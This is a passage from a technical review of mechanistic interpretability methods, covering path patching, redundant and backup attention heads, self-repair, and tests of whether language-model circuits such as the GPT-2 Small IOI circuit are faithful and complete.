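The name and position signals of the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small come close to this case. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four earlier heads at the second "John" with outputs from sentences in which the first "John" was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name and kept the position, the drop was under 8% as large. The edges from the four heads to the S-Inhibition heads therefore carry almost none of the name signal, which must arrive by other paths.

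Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. First, for each value B can take, some value of A must produce it. Second, B must lie on every path from A to C. The hiker example fails the second condition because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as causing the hiker to duck. The example with two signals fails the first because A can't change the position that B writes.

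Mueller expects both conditions to fail for most components of a neural network, because many inputs influence each component and many paths go around it. He suggests the whole residual stream between two layers as an exception, since everything has to pass through it. But this satisfies only the condition about paths. If B in the example were the entire stream, A would still change only the part that C ignores.

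The problem remains even if effects in networks are matters of degree, an objection he considers, because A can have a strong effect on B, and B on C, while A has a very small effect on C. He advises reading each edge as a local relation and assuming nothing about components that are not directly linked, unless what lies between them meets such conditions.

However, requiring every component to affect the output can hide real steps. An earlier study traced the circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature, an interpretable direction in the activations, that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the feature had no incoming edges. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this feature's activation instead of on the logits. He found that features for single numbers feed features for lists of numbers, which feed features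 for increasing sequences. Those steps matter for explaining how the model represents succession, even if ablating them barely changes the answer. But including every such local link would make the graph too large to read. Mueller also argues that testing one component at a time misses causes when several are each sufficient on their own.

### When an isolated path is the route the network uses

To claim that an effect travels along a particular path, researchers have to test the whole path. They can send the source value along that path alone, or send it along every other path and keep this one at its base value. In the small network, sending the source value only along the path from the input through F and G changes the output by 16. Keeping only that path at its base value changes the output by 10 instead of 30, a difference of 20. The two results differ because G combines its inputs nonlinearly,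 but both show that the path is a major route. If only one of the tests gives a large effect, the path matters only when the rest of the network is in a particular state, and researchers should specify that state.

Paths that cancel each other need to be tested together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a component that outputs roughly the negative of its input, which a component might learn to do to erase unhelpful information from the residual stream. The input then reaches the model's output along two paths that nearly cancel. Patching either path alone has a large effect, but on real prompts both change together and the output hardly changes. A single path can therefore have a large effect even if the behaviour doesn't depend on the information it carries.

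Freezing also puts the network in states that no prompt produces. In the small network, G reads 3 or 6 in ordinary runs, but 5 when only F takes its source value. In the IOI experiment, the Name Movers form their queries from a stream in which one head's output comes from a sentence with three unrelated names and the other heads' outputs come from the sentence about Mary and John. If components respond to these conflicting inputs in a way they never would on real text, freezing has created part of the measured effect. Tests of finished circuits share this problem. Hanna and colleagues note that a component inside the circuit may receive a mixture of base and source inputs, so its output can differ from its value in either run.

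Researchers can limit such mixtures but not remove them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use one source prompt for all the paths they treat as unimportant. If three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages them, a shared source prompt gives an average that occurs when the model runs on that prompt, while three different prompts may give one that never occurs. Using source prompts that differ little from the base prompt should also help. Researchers can also check how the receivers respond to the patch. The Name Movers shifted their attention towards the first "John", as the IOI account predicts, which makes it less likely that the patch had merely disrupted them.

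Frozen components also can't change in response to the patch, even if they would in an ordinary run. Later Name Movers depend on earlier ones, for example, so Wang and colleagues switched to ordinary activation patching to measure the combined effect of the S-Inhibition heads' signals. A path that passes all of these tests is a route between components on the prompts tested, but the tests don't show which directions in the activations carry the signal or whether the model uses the same route on other text.

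## Redundant and backup components

A patching experiment changes one component or path and measures the effect. If another component can produce the same result, the measured effect may be close to zero even though the patched component was contributing. In the IOI circuit, for example, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

### Overdetermination and preemption

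Mueller describes two forms of the problem with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock is enough to break it. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment. The bottle would still break if either throw were removed alone, which would suggest that neither throw caused the break. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Removing Suzy's throw again makes no difference, although only her rock broke the bottle.

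Mueller illustrates overdetermination with two hypothetical neurons that each push a third close to its maximum activation, so that both together push it hardly any further. The two neurons may have different functions. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, but both might raise the probability of country names on a narrow set of prompts. More varied prompts could then distinguish them. In preemption, one active component makes a second one ineffective, and ablating the first lets the second take over.

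In a case of preemption, Mueller expects ablation to find the first component but miss the second until the first has been ablated. But ablation finds the first only if the second does not fully compensate for its loss, and a 5% drop would be easy to overlook. Path patching still revealed the Name Movers because it freezes the other heads, which stops them from compensating.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. He nevertheless rejected the view that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, testing one component at a time will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

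### AND, OR and sums

Noising and denoising patches also miss different components. Suppose two senders, A1 and A2, feed a receiver B that determines the output. Each sender has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table gives the value of B.

| How B combines the senders | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with A1 noised | Corrupted run with A1 denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
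| AND (1 if both are 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (1 if at least one is 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising A1 has no effect in the OR case because A2 still has its clean value, and denoising A1 has no effect in the AND case because A2 still has its corrupted value. Both patches have an effect in the sum case. The same is true of A2. Heimersheim and Nanda's invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit contains an AND, so denoising its attention head alone did not restore the completion.

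Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out how this affects circuit-search algorithms. In the OR case, ACDC, which cuts edges one by one, would cut the edge from A1 because B stays at 1. The edge from A2 then becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. The search therefore finds only one of the two edges, and the order of testing determines which.

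Gradient estimates such as edge attribution patching (EAP) give both inputs to an OR gate a score of zero. If we write the OR as A1 + A2 − A1·A2, the gradient with respect to A1 is 1 − A2, which is zero in the clean run, where both inputs are 1. The gradient with respect to A2 is 1 − A1, which is also zero.

Combining noising and denoising solves the problem for two senders that are active at the same time, but not for preemption. Suppose A2 outputs 1 only when the prompt is clean and A1 is missing. A2 is then 0 in both the unpatched clean and corrupted runs, so patching its activation from either run into the other changes nothing. Noising A1 doesn't change B either, because A2 then outputs 1. B falls to 0 only if the researcher noises A1 and holds A2 at 0.

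### Separating the three structures in GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues ran existing search methods with both noising and denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as additive. This works only if the two searches keep similar numbers of edges, so they used circuits of equal size. If noising kept many more edges, some additive edges would appear only in its circuit and be misclassified as AND edges.

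The classification was tested on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two edges that lead to the same receiver. For AND edges, removing one changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For additive edges, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The edges in an OR group nearly always came from heads of the same class in the published circuit, while AND groups joined heads of different classes. This fits the idea that OR edges connect interchangeable copies of a mechanism, and it is the closest thing so far to the overdetermination that Mueller found missing.

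The proportions of the three types depended heavily on the search method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of each, whereas Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to select the edges to keep, gave many more additive edges. We therefore can't infer from the counts how much of GPT-2 Small's computation is redundant.

Chen and colleagues then compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by noising and denoising together. They used ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks: IOI, the year-completion task that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, and an agreement task in which "Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves". The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges, and each comparison used circuits of the same size.

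To measure completeness, they deleted each circuit from the full model and checked how badly the model then did the task. This is simpler than the completeness score of Wang and colleagues, which compares the circuit and the model after removing the same components from both. Deleting the combined circuits clearly did more damage, as one would expect if deleting the noising circuits had left redundant edges in the model.

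The combined circuits were also more stable. For each setting, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. On the IOI task, with circuits of 5,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits from ACDC differed on an average of 127 more edges than pairs of combined circuits. The gap was about 510 edges for Edge Pruning and 14.5 for EAP, which varies much less between runs. With circuits of 100 edges, the gaps were 3.4 for ACDC, 8.4 for Edge Pruning and 0.6 for EAP.

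The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits did, and better than circuits from denoising alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that so little change in faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

But this result follows from the OR row of the table. A circuit that keeps A1 and leaves out A2 still gives B the value 1, as the full model does. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every additive edge and one edge from each OR group. We therefore cannot tell from a high faithfulness score whether a redundant path is missing. A search for the most faithful circuit of a given size will tend to drop redundant paths, because it can replace their edges with ones that raise the score.

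### The discovery of self-repair

Every class of head in Wang and colleagues' circuit had several members, so they ablated all the Name Movers together to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell so little that they repeated the path patching with the Name Movers ablated. Other heads now affected the logits directly, and the researchers named the eight with the largest effects Backup Name Movers.

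In the intact model, four of these eight heads behaved much like Name Movers. Another two attended equally to both names and copied them, and the last two mainly copied the subject's name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and could therefore favour spare mechanisms.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how the backups take over. Ablating the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts and raised the combined direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

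In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on prompts that ask for facts. Another layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the token the model considers most likely. An ablation that lowers this token's score can therefore also reduce the suppression from those MLP layers.

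### Causes of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the same happens with single heads on general text. In one experiment, they ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn on 1 million tokens from the model's training data, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit:

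self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better with an attention head removed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and identified two causes.

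The final normalisation step is one reason that ablating a head can lower a logit by less than the head contributed. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up every remaining contribution. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales up the remaining contributions by 2%. The logit then falls to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so rescaling alone makes up 0.29 of the lost 0.5.

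Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

The other cause is a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components have written. When the head is missing, these neurons have less to erase. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt.

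Copy suppression contributes to self-repair in a similar way. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied one of the two heads in the IOI circuit that lower the correct answer's logit. They found that it attends to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. Without the Name Movers' contribution to its input, the head attended about equally to both names. Ablating the Name Movers therefore removes support for "Mary" but also reduces this head's suppression of "Mary".

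### Self-repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of name-moving heads to zero on IOI prompts and divided the resulting repair into three parts: the change in the copy-suppression heads, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

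They also ablated enough name-moving heads in each of six Pythia models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model more than made up the loss, ending 0.05 above its original logit difference, while the largest ended 0.38 below. Part of the reason is that copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest can recover much more by suppressing less.

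On this task, ablation understates a head's importance much less in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter one, but the larger model still has backups. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.85 logits of direct contribution from the larger model, and the logit difference fell by 0.58. It fell by 0.88 when they also held the heads that respond to the ablation at their normal outputs. They had to hold 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A researcher who tests heads one by one could easily miss a backup spread over so many.

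Some behaviours may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for animacy in four models. After removing each circuit from the graph, the researchers repeated the same search (EAP-IG) on the remaining edges and found no other circuit with meaningful faithfulness in any model. They note that this test could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of edges.

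### Backups as counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components respond all along, rather than switching on when another component fails, and that ablation only makes their response visible. They moved the activation of an important component in steps, rather than deleting it, from its normal value towards its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Their scale, λ, is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint, where the activation favours neither answer, and −1 at the partner's value. Setting λ to −1 is an ordinary activation patch.

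A component that switches on after damage should contribute the same amount until the signal becomes weak enough, and then suddenly contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that the contribution of a later component roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = constant + γ·λ

If the slope γ is negative, the component supports the answer more, or opposes it less, as the signal weakens. They call such a component a counterweight.

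The researchers tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons and measured 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights.

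An experiment in GPT-2 Small varied two of the three Name Movers and measured the ten heads of the IOI circuit in later layers. Seven of the ten responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these were Backup Name Movers. The head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Most of the compensation therefore came from weaker suppression by that head.

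These measurements show a gradual response, but they do not establish that it is linear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a curve predicted the intermediate steps better than a straight line on the true-or-false task. The results of Gong and colleagues also point to a gradual response. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed more Name Movers.

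If the response is gradual, the measured self-repair depends on how far an ablation moves the signal, which researchers usually do not control. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one Name Mover's output with its average, the result fell outside the range between the normal and partner values for 40% of prompt pairs.

### Finding backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the Name Movers and then searching again. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general score. They measured the effect of ablating each remaining head after removing a chosen set of components, then subtracted the effect of ablating that head in the intact model. In the OR example, noising A2 has no effect at first but has a full effect once A1 is removed, while noising an irrelevant component has no effect in either case. They proved that scoring components one at a time in the intact model can give a backup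 the same score as an irrelevant component.

With the three Name Movers removed, the score ranked a random Backup Name Mover above a random other head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact model did so 67% of the time. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, which is below chance. A head therefore backs up particular components rather than model components in general. Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, so these heads were responsible for much of the repair.

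The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with direct measurements of how much each head repaired. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. They also used the scores to add heads to induction circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The added heads helped more than randomly chosen heads in all eight, but more than the next strongest induction heads in only five.

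### Whether a backup belongs to the circuit

The rock example gives a reason to leave backups out. If Suzy's rock arrived first, Billy's did not break the bottle. Similarly, an explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes ordinary sentences could leave out heads that take over only when someone ablates the Name Movers. It is also unclear where a rule that includes backups should stop, because each removed set can have its own backups and part of the recovery after ablation comes from a normalisation step that no circuit diagram lists.

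The argument for including backup heads in a circuit is that people use circuits to predict what will happen when they change a model. Anyone who ablated the three Name Movers to stop GPT-2 Small from completing these sentences would fail, and a circuit without the backup heads would not explain why. Gong and colleagues agree, arguing that a causal explanation has to cover how other components take over. Wang and colleagues included the eight backup heads in their 26-head circuit, even though they said these heads do not normally move the name.

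Ahmad and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that these heads act only after damage. Their slopes come from activations between the values that the Name Movers take on two real prompts. If these heads respond the same way when the Name Movers' signal varies naturally, they contribute to the answer on some ordinary prompts and belong to the circuit on either view.

Whether a circuit should include a head that really is inactive until another head is removed depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. A circuit that explains how the model produced its answers on a set of prompts can leave the head out, but one meant to predict the effects of editing the model has to include it and should specify which removals activate it.

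## Testing whether a circuit is complete

A circuit meant to predict the effects of editing a model should change in the same way as the model when researchers remove the same components from both. Wang and colleagues stated this requirement as a formula, along with their two other criteria for a good circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model, C a circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside C. C \ K is the circuit without the components in the set K, and M \ K is the full model without them. The three criteria are:

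- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Wang and colleagues call the quantity in the second criterion the incompleteness score. When K is empty, this score is the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also faithful. The full model trivially meets the first two criteria, and the third excludes circuits that include components that do nothing.

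In the earlier example, a model has two parallel copies of a mechanism, P and Q, either of which produces the answer. The circuit P is faithful, but its incompleteness score is large because setting K = P removes the whole circuit, while the model still answers correctly through Q. The circuit that contains both P and Q is complete and minimal. Removing one component of P changes nothing while Q is intact, but the definition of minimality allows researchers to remove Q first, after which every component of P is essential.

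The IOI circuit consists of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small, each at the token position where it acts, which make up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. The full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit reproduces 87% of it.

To test minimality, Wang and colleagues usually chose K to be the other heads in the same class as the head being tested. When they removed all four S-Inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring one of them raised it to between 0.43 and 1.01, depending on the head. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value for some K. Two Backup Name Movers barely reached this threshold, each raising the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45 after the researchers removed all the Name Movers and the heads that oppose the right answer.

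### Searching for a subset that exposes a gap

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing each one means averaging over many sentences for both the circuit and the model. A circuit of 1,000 edges has about 10^301 subsets. Researchers therefore can't test every subset and can only search for a subset K with a high incompleteness score.

Wang and colleagues searched in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time. At each step, the search drew ten random candidates from the heads still in the circuit and added one to K, aiming for the highest incompleteness score. They repeated this search ten times.

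Every random subset and every class gave a low incompleteness score. The greedy search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets Wang and colleagues list contain four to seven heads from different classes. One has two Name Movers, two induction heads and a head that copies information from the previous token. The researchers could not explain why removing these combinations makes the circuit and the model behave differently, so the high scores do not show which components are missing from the circuit.

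They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads or the two that lower the right answer's logit. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the published circuit, probably because the two omitted groups have opposite effects on that logit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that this circuit was incomplete. But the greedy search found similarly high incompleteness scores for both circuits. The published circuit's 13 additional heads made it more complete under simple removals but did not clearly improve the worst case.

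### Removing the whole circuit

Many researchers now test completeness in the cheaper way that Chen and colleagues did, by removing the entire circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put both criteria on a common scale:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

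F(∅) is the logit difference when every component in the graph is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Chen and colleagues tested completeness by removing the circuit instead of using the subset definition, because testing too few subsets can give unreliable results.

Arora and colleagues' version of the removal test is the subset test with K = C, since removing all of C from the circuit leaves nothing. The faithfulness test is the subset test with K empty. A circuit that passes both may still fail for other subsets K.

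For example, suppose a model produces an answer when component A is active and at least one of B and B′ is active:

answer = A AND (B OR B′)

All three are active on the prompts studied, and a researcher proposes the circuit {A, B}. In the table, 1 means the answer appears.

| Components removed | Circuit {A, B} | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

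The circuit is perfectly faithful, and removing it eliminates the behaviour, so it passes both of the tests that need little compute. It fails the subset definition of completeness because removing B alone stops the circuit from producing the behaviour, while the full model can still produce it using B′.

Removing A is enough to eliminate the behaviour here, so any circuit that contains A passes the removal test. Similarly, ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small reverses the sign of the logit difference in the IOI task, so removing almost any circuit that includes this layer would eliminate the behaviour.

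Chen and colleagues proved that, for simple gates that feed the output directly, the smallest circuit that passes the removal test contains every OR edge and every additive edge, but only one edge from each AND group. A faithful circuit must also include the other AND edges, so testing both properties is much better than testing only one. This result does not extend to nested gates, as the missing B′ shows.

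### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about which components belong to a circuit and what quantity each one computes. If the hypothesis is correct, a component's activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input for which that quantity is the same. Researchers make all these swaps at once, choosing among the matching inputs at random, and replace every activation outside the circuit with one from an arbitrary input. They then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

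In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads supposedly pass on only which name repeats and where it first occurred. If so, their activations on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When Alice and John went to the park, John gave a ring to" should be interchangeable. If swapping them changes the answer, the heads also carry information that is missing from the explanation. An ordinary faithfulness test could not detect this, because it leaves the circuit's components running on the original sentence.

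Causal scrubbing can also detect a redundant component that a faithfulness test misses, if the inputs are varied enough. Suppose B = A1 OR A2, and the explanation includes only A1. On an input where both are 1, replacing A2 has no effect on B. On an input where both are 0, the replacement for A2 may come from an input where A2 is 1, which changes B from 0 to 1. If A1 and A2 are 1 on every input in the dataset, causal scrubbing cannot detect that A2 is missing from the explanation.

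Causal scrubbing, like the path patching of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, gives each path its own copy of the components on it. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. In their induction test, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues exchanged inputs only along the paths that the standard account treats as unimportant, so the low score reflects missing paths, not mistakes about what the included components compute.

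Even a perfect score leaves some errors undetected. If an explanation omits two paths whose effects cancel, replacing both may leave average performance unchanged.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
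- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the intact model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a randomly added path usually does.

They applied the tests to two circuits in tiny transformers compiled from known programs and to four circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the year circuit performs the year-completion task that Conmy and colleagues also used.

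| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Year completion | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from small toy models, while the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small.

A circuit fails the equivalence test even if it scores only slightly below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half. The independence test comes closer to testing completeness and is stricter than requiring average performance to vanish. But the circuit {A, B} would pass it, because the model's score without A is the same on every prompt. None of the three tests searches over subsets, so none replaces the subset definition.

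A circuit passes the first two tests when the data show no significant difference or dependence, so passing is easier with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real problem.

The minimality test of Shi and colleagues also conflicts with completeness when a model has redundant components. In the example with two parallel mechanisms, P and Q, removing any single edge has no effect, so the complete circuit fails the test. The same circuit is minimal under the definition of Wang and colleagues, which allows other components to be removed first. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Some of these edges may be useless, but others may belong to backups that a complete circuit should contain.

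Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing equally large random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The published circuits therefore contain important components, though they fall short of the ideal.

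Shi and colleagues found that ablating the IOI or year circuit with activations from a source prompt did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when they ablated with zeros. The fully ablated model's score, F(∅), is therefore not always the lowest possible, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### How ablation choices change faithfulness

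The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left all connections between the remaining heads intact. They replaced the ablated activations with averages, and also ablated the circuit's own heads at every token position except the one where the circuit uses them.

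Miller and colleagues varied these choices and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating heads. Using activations from single sentences instead of averages gave lower scores, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Ablating edges at the specified positions best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. This method gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model did.

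Smaller details also affected the scores, which were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence and rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Scores were higher, too, when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, instead of dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. A prompt on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate an average of percentages. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the prompt scores 10,000%.

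Even with a fixed method, scores vary widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Some disagreements arise because different ablations require the circuit to do different tasks. One of the compiled transformers calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so the edge does not belong to the circuit under that ablation. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so the edge is necessary under zero ablation.

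This explains why ACDC seemed to do poorly on the two compiled transformers when it used source activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the circuits needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the output with the circuits needed under source activations, ACDC recovered them perfectly, as did two other algorithms they had adapted to work with edges.

For the IOI task, they recommend zero ablation if researchers want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if they take that decision as given. Seth and colleagues say their CircuitKIT library reports six kinds of check instead of a single number because faithfulness scores are sensitive.

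### Two circuits from 2026

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons that handle subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked neurons with RelP on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, kept the highest-ranked ones, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs per pattern. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both faithfulness and the removal test, averaged over the four patterns.

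This is strong evidence that a small number of neurons control the choice of verb form on these sentences. It is much weaker evidence of completeness, because a set of 200 neurons has about 10^60 subsets and the two scores cover only two of them. The circuits also contain no attention heads, although information about the subject must reach the verb's position through attention.

The edges were far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach faithfulness above 80%. A small set of neurons can therefore be nearly sufficient even when it involves many pathways.

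*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines how models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. A prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. In its account of Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 1,152 attention heads, some heads store the class of each example at its label. Later "reader" heads find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels, while "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label.

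The faithfulness test replaced the outputs of all heads except the identified ones at the last position of the prompt. All heads ran normally at earlier positions, so the test covers how the model uses the stored examples but not how it stores them. The measure was the margin, the natural logarithm of the odds of the correct label over the other one.

Whether the test worked depended on the replacement values. When these were averages over ordinary text, a first set of 67 heads did no better than random heads or no heads. Averages over similar prompts gave usable results, but only if those prompts used the same pair of labels. An early version of the test mixed label pairs, which can shift the margin by up to 1 in either direction.

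With 79 heads and replacement values from matching prompts, the margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 for short labels such as "foo", and from 1.14 to 0.67 for rarer invented words. Gao and Gao say the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. Dividing the circuit's margin by the model's gives 49% for the short labels and 59% for the rarer ones. Arora and colleagues' formula, which subtracts the margin with no heads, gives 59% and 51% respectively.

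Gao and Gao later added 110 heads found using labels with ordinary meanings, such as "animal" and "food". The resulting 189 heads outperformed the intact model, with margins of 1.44 and 2.40, because many of the excluded late heads reduce performance. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

This conclusion does not follow under Wang and colleagues' definition. Faithfulness measures distance from the model in either direction, and the 189-head circuit, with gaps of 0.89 and 1.26, is further from the model than the 79-head circuit, with gaps of 0.28 and 0.47. If removing the other heads more than doubles the margin, those heads contribute to the model's behaviour, even though they make its answers worse.

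The same 189 heads are also a real example of what the removal test can miss. In the version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions, removing them lowered the margins by 0.61 and 1.00, almost exactly as much as removing every head, so the other heads appeared to contribute nothing. But removing the others and keeping the 189 raised the margins by 0.43 and 1.29. A likely explanation is that brakes have nothing to suppress once the readers are gone, so their effect is visible only while the circuit is running.

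### When a circuit exhausts the causal pathways

A researcher can say that a circuit exhausts the causal pathways behind a behaviour, on a chosen set of prompts, if five conditions hold.

1. The graph includes every part of the model that could carry the behaviour. Parts outside the graph keep running during the tests, so the circuit gets credit for what they do. This applies to the MLP layers in the IOI work, the attention heads in the neuron circuits, and all positions before the last in the test of in-context learning.

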